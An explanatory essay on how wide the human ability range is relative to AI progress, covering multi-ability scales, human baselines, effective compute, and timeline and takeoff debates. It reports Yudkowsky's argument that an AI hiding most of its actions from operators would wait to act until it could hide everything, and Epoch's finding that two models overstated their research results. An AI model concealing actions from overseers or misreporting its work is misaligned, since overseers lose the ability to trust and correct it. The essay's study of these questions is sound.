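This objection is strongest against a scale that includes both people and AI. Among models alone, a single number summarises performance fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues could explain 81% of the variation on average, although Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test with images. A single number, the general factor *g*, also summarises human test scores reasonably well. But people and models have different patterns of strengths, so a person and a model at the same position on a shared scale may be able to do very different things.

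### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four. Each group of people and each model now has four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and each benchmark gives every ability its own weight, w₁ to w₄:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty)

Here c is the score from random guessing and S is an S-shaped curve like the one in Epoch's formula. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab didn't choose the four abilities in advance. It named them after the benchmarks that turned out to depend on them most:

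| Ability | Typical tests | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | biology, chemistry and advanced mathematics | above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | abstract and visual puzzles | probably above average people, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | long tasks on a computer, such as programming | about level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | simple science and reading questions | below people, but nobody has tested recent models |

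If trends continue, models will match domain experts in fluid intelligence in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028, and will pass committees of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027. On this version, AI is at different points in the human range for different abilities, so there is no single date when it crosses that range.

The science result is hard to reconcile with the earlier single scale. In science, every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups, but on the single scale, models reached the level of domain experts only in 2025. The lab thinks the science result reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science. On WMDP Chemistry, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, chemists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

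The bigger problem is missing data. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit such a sparse table equally well, and at first the calculation produced different abilities on different runs. The lab then assumed that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, that a committee is at least as good as its members, and that a new version of a model is probably better than the previous one. The lab therefore assumed the order of these human groups and estimated only the distances between them.

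Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and fitted the scores just as well. In those four, the best models were about to pass every human group in agentic capabilities but were still below average people in fluid intelligence. The nine human groups have only about fifty scores in total, which is too few to show which version is right.

### How good are the human baselines?

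A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on a test that AI models also take. Most benchmarks don't have one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found a human baseline in 146 of them and none in 305.

Where human baselines exist, they are often poor. Wei and colleagues reviewed them in 2025 and concluded that they were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support comparisons between people and AI. Such reviews have found small or convenience samples, people and models taking different sets of questions, and results without any measure of uncertainty, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

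The scores behind the policy lab's scale have several of these problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, experts in the original study scored 81.2%, while experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A model that scored 75% would have beaten the second group but not the first. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the 89.8% for domain experts is the MMLU paper's estimate, based on the 95th percentile of students' exam results. The policy lab later reassigned the 89.8% to a group of top high-school students and moved the olympiad medallist from top performer to domain expert.

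Scores near the bottom of a test are even less informative. Skilled generalists got 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. People who knew far less science would have scored about the same, so the test can't show how far below the experts the generalists are.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends stating the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. With these details, readers could at least tell which part of the human range the baseline represents.

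Romero and colleagues want to go further and compare AI with the whole world population. They rate a question by how few people could answer it. If each level is ten times harder to reach than the last, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. Since nobody can test everyone, they use language models to estimate the world population's results from those of a known sample.

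To check this, they had language models predict the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup, such as younger participants. On a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points, compared with about seven when using the subgroup's own results. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and they correlated less well with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' own results did (about 0.83).

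Even perfect estimates of this kind wouldn't show how far apart people are, because the levels, like IQ, measure rank. If only one person in a thousand can answer a question, the other 999 may come close or may not even understand it.

### Measuring the range in effective compute

Another way to measure the human range is by how much more computation AI needs to get from one end to the other. Developers improve models by using more computation for training and by finding better algorithms and data. Epoch AI combines the two in a measure called effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a developer uses three times as much computation as last year, and better methods make it possible to get the same result with a fifth as much, effective compute has grown 15-fold, or by about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

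The gain in efficiency is very uncertain, partly because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. The guess in Epoch's essay is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The gain also depends on scale, so a tenfold gain measured on small models may not be tenfold on large ones. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large.

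Ho and colleagues estimated how much computation alone improves a model, using three families of models whose members were trained the same way. On average, ten times as much computation added about 0.39 units on their scale. If that holds for the policy lab's human groups, going from the average human to the domain expert would take about five orders of magnitude more computation, and going from the average human to the top performer would take about ten. The three families differed a lot, though, so the first figure could be from four to seven.

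### Greenblatt's estimate

Other conversions use SDs of human ability. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates, "with huge error bars", that ten times as much effective compute makes AI about 1.2 SDs more able relative to the people in a profession. The same increase also allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

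Part of the evidence comes from exams, on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by an average of 1.2 SDs. The gap was 0.5 SDs on the SAT (an American college entrance test), 1.2 on the law school entrance test, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of a graduate school entrance test, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude.

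The figure is similar for OpenAI's reasoning models. Results on Codeforces and on AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, improved by about one SD from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large. But Greenblatt is counting compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise on problems and get rewards for correct answers. Total training compute may have increased by much less.

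Brain size suggests a larger effect. Greenblatt assumes that one SD of brain size is 12% of volume and corresponds to 0.3 SDs of IQ. Making a brain ten times the normal size takes about 20 successive 12% increases, which would add six SDs of IQ. If a larger AI model also needs proportionally more data, making it ten times as large takes a hundred times the computation, so the gain falls to three SDs per tenfold increase in computation. This calculation extends a weak correlation far beyond any human brain, and the same correlation gives the wrong answer when used to compare the IQs of men and women. Greenblatt gives the calculation little weight, but it raises the overall estimate somewhat.

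Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 SDs while its total training computation grew less than threefold, which is roughly four SDs per order of magnitude. A single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and Greenblatt settles on two to four. The figure might be closer to one if the program couldn't search through possible moves during a game.

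SDs may also be the wrong unit near the top of the human range. Greenblatt considers another rule, in which each order of magnitude improves AI's rank within a profession by a factor of 20. In a profession of two million people, going from 1,000th place to first would take 2.3 orders of magnitude under this rule, but only 1.3 if each one added 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt expects the ranking rule to be more accurate around the level of the best humans, because AI has historically taken a long time to pass them, and the SD rule to be more accurate beyond that level.

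### An estimate from test questions

Another estimate, from 2026, puts the gain at about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs, per order of magnitude of effective compute. On a typical IQ test question, people's chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. On a typical benchmark, AI models' scores rise from 10% to 90% over about one order of magnitude of effective compute. The estimate assumes that these two ranges are equivalent. Both vary a great deal in width, so the estimate has an uncertainty range of 25 to 100 IQ points.

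The two estimates give very different costs for six SDs, or 90 IQ points, which is the distance from an IQ of 70 to an IQ of 160:

| | Greenblatt | From test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per order of magnitude | 1.2 SDs (18 IQ points) | 3.3 SDs (50 IQ points) |
| Orders of magnitude for six SDs | 5 | 1.8 |
| Increase in effective compute | 100,000-fold | about 60-fold |
| Assumed growth per year | 1.2 orders of magnitude | about 1 order of magnitude |
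| Time | about 4 years | just under 2 years |

Actual IQ tests fit Greenblatt's figure better. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models an IQ test whose questions are not online. The best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year, so this rate is close to Greenblatt's 18 points. This rate could be too low, because a model with very uneven abilities may improve a lot on some questions while others hold down its total score.

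Epoch's index also suggests that 50 points may be too many. The highest score rose by 11 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. At that pace, models need about a year and a half to go from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI and more than four years on WeirdML. If those benchmarks were typical, an order of magnitude would be worth only 12 to 32 IQ points. However, a benchmark contains both easy and hard questions, so scores rise more slowly than the chance of solving any one question. Correcting for this would raise the estimate.

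The two estimates aren't strictly comparable. In Greenblatt's, part of each order of magnitude goes to running more and faster copies, while in the other, all of it goes to ability. If all of it went to ability in Greenblatt's estimate too, the gain in ability would be larger and the gap between the estimates smaller. The SDs also refer to different populations. Greenblatt's are meant for people within a profession, though the evidence comes from test-takers and programming contestants. The other estimate uses IQ points, which refer to the general population. A profession usually contains a narrower range of people, so one SD within it may be a smaller difference in ability.

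Among the policy lab's human groups, domain experts were about five orders of magnitude above average people. At 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude, that would put the experts six SDs above average, a level that only a few people alive should reach if ability follows a bell curve. Far more people than that have PhDs in chemistry, so much of their lead over crowd workers on chemistry questions must come from years of study. AI has to acquire that knowledge through training too, so getting from a crowd worker's results to a chemist's can take far more computation than the difference in their IQs would suggest.

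## What follows for AI timelines and takeoff speed?

Forecasters care how much computation separates a crowd worker from a chemist because of an argument about how much warning people will get:

1. The human range is narrow.
2. AI advances along the same scale as people, and doesn't slow down when it reaches them.
3. So AI will pass from weak to top human ability in a short time.
4. So society won't have time to react.

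The human range is "narrow" in the relevant sense only if it is small compared with how far AI moves in a year, because crossing time is distance divided by speed. Wechsler's ratios, W points and counts of scientific papers are all evidence about the first premise, but nobody knows how to convert them into months of AI progress. Estimates in effective compute can be converted, with large uncertainty. The second premise is doubtful wherever people and AI find different things hard. If models beat chemists at recalling chemistry but lose to them at visual puzzles, there is no single scale on which AI approaches the human range. Crossing times test step 3 directly, one skill at a time. They don't show whether a crossing was fast because the range is narrow or because progress is rapid, but someone who only wants to predict the next crossing may not need to know.

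Step 4 needs a further premise about how quickly people react. Three years is a long time for a software company but not for a legislature, and we can't determine which of them matters more by measuring human ability.

DragonGod reversed the argument. If the human range is wide, years will pass between AI able enough to matter economically and AI able enough to threaten humanity's existence. Researchers could then try their safety methods on weaker systems, correct what fails, and perhaps use those systems to help with the next ones. If the gap is short, the methods will have to work across a large jump in ability without a prior test.

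This version has weaknesses too. A wide range gives us more years only if AI progress doesn't speed up within it. The argument also assumes that AI becomes useful near the bottom of the range and dangerous near the top. But pocket calculators were useful long before any machine had general abilities, and a system with mediocre judgement and an expert's knowledge of pathogens could be dangerous while still well inside the range.

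### From median-level to top-level AI

For timelines, the width of the range determines how much one milestone reveals about another:

date of top-level AI = date of median-level AI + distance / speed

If AI takes only a few months to go from median to top human level, a forecaster who can date median-level AI can date top-level AI almost as well. If it takes several years, errors about the speed of progress start to matter. For example, five orders of magnitude of computation seem to separate average people from domain experts. Covering them would take about four years if effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and about eight if it grows half as fast. In 1957, knowing that a program played chess like a beginner would have helped very little in predicting the state of computer chess in 2006. In the 2020s, AI crossed the human range quickly enough that the date it entered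 the range was a much better guide to the date it reached the top.

Forecasts of "human-level AI" often don't say which humans they mean, but other differences in wording can matter even more. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Both definitions require AI to beat people, so the 69-year gap can't come from a choice between median and top humans.

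### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had offered against him on it. That bet was probably one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a participant in the discussion that followed also counted as a win for Yudkowsky. He also argued that crossing the gap had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1.

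Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, but years are a poor unit here because far more people and computers worked on AI in 2025 than in 1955. If the effort had grown by 20% a year throughout, about 60% of all the effort put into AI would fall in the last five years. If it had doubled every year, 97% would. The crossing was also unfinished in 2025, since AI had not reached Einstein's level. Measured from GPT-4o, it had lasted little more than a year.

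Yudkowsky later explained that by "distance" he meant the time AI would take to go from looking like a village idiot to looking like Einstein. He had been wrong about that time, so he gave up his original version of the short-crossing claim. He didn't concede that people differ widely in ability, and he hadn't thought that anyone was discussing how much room there is above Einstein.

### What had the picture predicted?

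The concession puzzled some of the people who discussed it. Adam Scholl had taken the picture to mean that we can learn little about how large differences in intelligence can be from the known differences between people, or between people and other animals. Recent progress in AI doesn't contradict that. The critic Scholl was answering accepted this and apologized for being sloppy, but Yudkowsky then told the critic there was nothing to take back.

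In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky also expected AI at some point to make a fast, local jump in capability, over weeks or hours, and become far smarter than anything else around. Scott Alexander described a hard takeoff as a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. A participant who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly recalled the claim that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. This participant thought that many of the predictions people around the institute made at the time only make sense on that assumption.

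Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, more than four years after Minerva solved half the problems on the MATH test. Nobody has started building the ring. Alexander's example has also aged badly because it put a famous proof and a huge feat of engineering at the same level of intelligence, whereas AI is now far better at proofs than at building things.

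Other participants thought the picture could still come true. One would consider the line on the graph close to vertical even if progress took ten more years and included another slump in AI research and two theoretical breakthroughs. It would be close to vertical on the timescale of evolution, but governments have to plan around budgets and elections, and the argument that there would be a lack of warning depends on that shorter timescale.

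### Do language models test the claim?

If language models cross the human range slowly, the reason may be how developers train them more than how widely people differ in ability. Thane Ruthenis, who doubts that language models will lead to general AI, argued that they reach roughly human level quickly because they learn to imitate human text, and the internet supplies plenty of ordinary text. He argued that progress then slows because text that would teach a model to imitate a very smart person is much harder to collect. If he is right, an AI that learned in some other way might not slow down near human level.

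Ryan Greenblatt disputed the premise that progress had slowed. He said that measures such as the length of the tasks AI can complete had kept rising smoothly, if anything a little faster than when developers were rapidly scaling up training on text. Ruthenis replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a model from random output to roughly human performance in months, while every step beyond that takes new research. Another participant suggested that the two agreed about the facts, but that Ruthenis was judging suddenness over a training run and Greenblatt over years of development.

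AlphaGo Zero comes closest to what Ruthenis had in mind, since it learned by playing itself and passed the best human players within one training run. Because the first Go programs had reached weak human level decades earlier, DragonGod didn't count such cases in favor of the picture, but allowed that they may be more relevant to how quickly a transformative AI would cross the human range. Their relevance depends on whether the next system starts from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did, or from what earlier systems have learned.

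Another participant thought that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. Language models have read far more than any person, including many descriptions of how to solve problems, and this hides how slowly they learn from each example. Extra knowledge raises performance less than extra intelligence does, so models that improve mainly by gaining knowledge would cross the human range slowly, even if the differences between the brains of idiots and geniuses are small.

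The evidence for this view is that a person improves much more than an AI does from playing a thousand games of chess or Go. But developers have had little reason to make AIs learn from fewer games, because a program can easily generate more by playing itself. Game-playing networks are also perhaps 100 times smaller than language models, which are very roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than human brains, and larger networks need less data. One respondent went further and doubted that there is a core of intelligence apart from knowledge. Human infants stand out from chimpanzees in how readily they copy others, people struggle to apply a skill in a distant field, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own fields. If knowing how to solve problems is a large part of intelligence, models that acquire such knowledge are becoming more intelligent in the ordinary sense.

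The picture might also be untested because AI hasn't yet reached the level of the village idiot. In 2025 participants doubted that AI working alone could replace even the worst members of many professions, though they made exceptions for therapy and tutoring. This reading is hard to refute unless its supporters say beforehand what would count as reaching that level. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis at least named a result that would undermine his own forecast. He expected that mathematics would not be "solved" by giving models much longer to reason, and wrote that if it were, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. The proofs of 2026 come much closer to solving mathematics than he expected, though they haven't done so.

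### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested measuring takeoff by economic growth instead of levels of intelligence. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he predicted that this would happen. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes 23 years.

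Christiano argued that before anyone built incredibly powerful AI, someone would build AI that was merely very powerful. It might not be enough for growth of 100% a year, but it could be enough for 50%, and he expected years to pass between the two. "Slow" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because AI would have larger effects on the world earlier. The world would already have changed beyond recognition by the time the most powerful systems arrived.

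Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument in detail. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% until the world suddenly ended. He accepted that there would be a slightly weaker AI before the decisive one, but not that it would have nearly the same effects. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. A faster way to design vaccines makes little difference when designing one takes a day and approving it takes months. Chimpanzees, by his estimate, have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10% of their impact.

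Christiano replied to the last example that AI's usefulness should rise more steadily because developers are trying to increase it. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their usefulness could jump when something else changed. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He thinks the history of apes and humans shows that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

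How far apart people are does not determine AI timelines or takeoff speed. A wide human range would give weaker systems more time to affect the economy before stronger ones replaced them, as Christiano expects, but regulation and slow adoption could use up that time. The comparison with chimpanzees is about the distance between species, and a single jump of that kind could take AI past the whole human range.

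One participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that anyone who expects superhuman AI very soon is expecting what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. World output had not doubled in four years or shown any visible effect of AI, so takeoff in his sense had not begun. If output first doubled within a single year in 2031, a slow takeoff would require it to have already doubled over the four years from the start of 2027, growing about 19% a year. A participant who reread part of the 2021 exchange thought Christiano's predictions had held up slightly better so far. He had expected more revenue and investment before general AI arrived, and smoother progress in programming.

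### How a wide range can go with a fast takeoff

If the human range is five orders of magnitude wide in effective compute, and human researchers can add one order of magnitude a year, AI would take five years to cross it. If each order of magnitude also makes AI research twice as fast, the five steps would take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a year, or just under two years in total. The next five, which cover an equal distance above the best human, would take 22 days.

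The numbers are invented, but they show that the human range can be wide even if the rest of the takeoff is very fast. The first step takes most of the time, when people still do most of the work.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, measures this process against the human range. One milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best person in the field but works faster and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. The next is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human, meaning that its lead over the superhuman AI researcher is twice that system's lead over an automated version of the median researcher at a leading AI company. The forecast estimates how long people alone would need for each step, then adjusts for help from AI.

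Suppose people alone would need two years to get from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's. At the same rate, the next step, which is twice as large, would take them four years. If AI made research 20 times as fast, that step would take about ten weeks. Under this definition, a wider human range also moves the later milestone further away, so the system that reaches it has to be more capable.

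The AI Futures Project's later model gives a large role to research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A researcher with more taste makes more progress with the same number of experiments. In the model, someone three SDs above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and the same factor applies again for every further three SDs:

research taste = 3.7^(SDs above the median / 3)

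An AI nine SDs above the median would then have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. The result depends heavily on how much human researchers differ:

| Ratio of taste at 3 SDs to the median | At 6 SDs | At 9 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.7 | 14 | 51 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

So if AI gains SDs at a given rate, takeoff is faster when the best researchers have much better taste than the median, because each further SD then adds more to the speed of research. This is the opposite of DragonGod's conclusion, because here AI progress is measured in SDs instead of fixed amounts of ability. How fast AI gains SDs is uncertain. The two estimates, 1.2 and 3.3 SDs per order of magnitude of effective compute, imply that one order of magnitude multiplies taste by 1.7 or 4.2.

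A critic of the model had no idea whether an AI nine SDs above the median would have 50 times better ideas. No human researcher is that far above the profession's median, so the figure extrapolates well beyond the human range. The critic also thought that adding up each researcher's taste undervalues the best researchers. If 0.3% of a company's staff have 3.7 times the median person's taste, they account for only about 1% of the total, but they may choose the direction for everyone else.

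### The supergenius argument

Takeoff could also speed up near the top of the human range even if AI doesn't contribute to AI research. In a May 2024 post titled *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable even without intelligence needing to improve intelligence*, the pseudonymous Towards Keeperhood (2024) argued that small improvements at Einstein's level bring very large gains in what someone can achieve.

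In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². Most physicists rejected light quanta for years, even after Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed his predictions about the photoelectric effect. Towards Keeperhood thinks Einstein was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections and following long arguments without a mistake. His brain didn't need three times as much training as theirs. If a small change in a brain's settings can make such a difference to what it achieves, a small change in an AI might too, and forecasts based on computing power alone would miss it.

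If ability follows a bell curve, Einstein's lead was probably small. Among eight billion people, the most able person would on average be about 0.15 SDs, or roughly two IQ points, ahead of the second. But nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far out. If the upper tail is thicker, Einstein may have been much more able than everyone else, and his achievements would need no special explanation.

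Whether his lead was large or small also depends on the unit. His achievements, like physicists' citations, fit either a small lead in ability with steep returns or a large lead with proportional returns. The two descriptions give different forecasts only if ability is tied to a resource that AI developers have to pay for. The comparison of training does this to some extent, so it is the more useful half of the argument.

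It may not carry over to AI, though. One commenter suggested that there was little evolutionary pressure for people to be good at abstract physics, because it did little to help them find food or raise children. Most brains would then be badly tuned for it, and a few lucky changes could make a huge difference. Developers already tune AI models for abstract reasoning, so similar improvements may no longer be available. Einstein and John von Neumann seem to fit this explanation, because their strengths differed as they might if chance had tuned their brains for different things. Von Neumann reportedly envied Einstein's physical intuition, and Einstein lacked von Neumann's skill in mathematics.

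Another objection is that the first person to reach a new level of ability gets credit for all the discoveries that had been just out of reach. A physicist slightly ahead of the rest could make a series of discoveries that others would have made a few years later, so a small lead would look enormous without any sudden rise in ability. A physicist with the same lead would also achieve less today, after thousands of able physicists have worked on the same problems, although another commenter thought that many easy discoveries may remain for anyone willing to work on unfashionable questions.

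These objections weaken the analogy between AI and Einstein's brain, but a very small lead could still be valuable. An AI that was slightly better than every physicist could make the next series of discoveries, and developers could run many copies of it.

### Experiments and computing power

Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and they share a limited number of chips. The AI Futures Project's model therefore combines labor and computing power with a formula from economics called constant elasticity of substitution, in which more of one input makes up only partly for a shortage of the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, it is

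experiments per year = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) describes how well one input replaces the other. When ρ is negative, more labor alone can raise the number of experiments only up to a limit. Some illustrative values:

| ρ | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times as many experiments | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 6.0 times | 32 times |

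In the first row, a company that gained a million AI researchers would run only twice as many experiments as before. In the last row, it could eventually run about 30 times as many. Human research labor has never grown a hundredfold while computing power stayed the same, so history is a poor guide to which row applies. The model's critic doubted whether the formula holds at such extremes, and noted that a superhuman researcher might learn to run experiments more efficiently.

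Research taste is valuable because it partly offsets this limit. A laboratory that can run only a thousand experiments a year gains a lot from choosing better ones. So a forecast of very fast takeoff depends on AI surpassing the best researchers in judgement as well as in speed and numbers.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a direct test of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results. Claude Fable 5 had led Epoch's capabilities index in June, so leading on general benchmarks doesn't guarantee good research judgement. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

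However, the human method was a success that stood out among many attempts by many people. A median researcher with the same budget might also have achieved 2%, or nothing. To place the models within the human range, Epoch would have to give the same task to several researchers who didn't know the answer. Without that comparison, the test shows that these models were well below some of the best human work on one AI research problem, but not whether they were below the typical researcher.

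### Where forecasters stand

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that equals or beats the best experts in nearly every kind of mental work also moved about a year and a half earlier.

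Much of the change came from time horizons, which the research organization METR measures by how long skilled people need for the tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, his earlier median. At the new rate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55. He also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder, which now had to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people one year instead of three. At the new rate, that change alone saves about six months. He admits that time horizons are a flawed measure but considers them the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming. Time has a true zero, so these forecasts can track AI's progress without first settling how far apart people are. But the human range matters when the forecasts cover AI that equals the top experts.

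Other forecasts vary widely. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project put the combined estimate of the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold at a 50% chance of general AI by 2030. AI companies tended to expect it sooner. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel laureates in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt says this is the only official company forecast he knows of. As of December 2026, AI has arguably reached that standard in mathematics, but Epoch's test suggests that it had not reached it in AI research in October.

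In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines because of what had happened in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

This reasoning assumes that other fields will follow the same pattern as mathematics. Computers can check proofs, so a model searching for one can test an idea without waiting for a long training run. AI research also has clear measures of success, since a new training method either improves a model or doesn't, but testing each method takes time and chips. Many other fields don't even have clear measures of success.

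The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, ten years after Patel's date for matching the best experts in every field. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because full automation may require more than expert ability. Patel and Erdil disagree more clearly about the next few years, when Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers and Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely.
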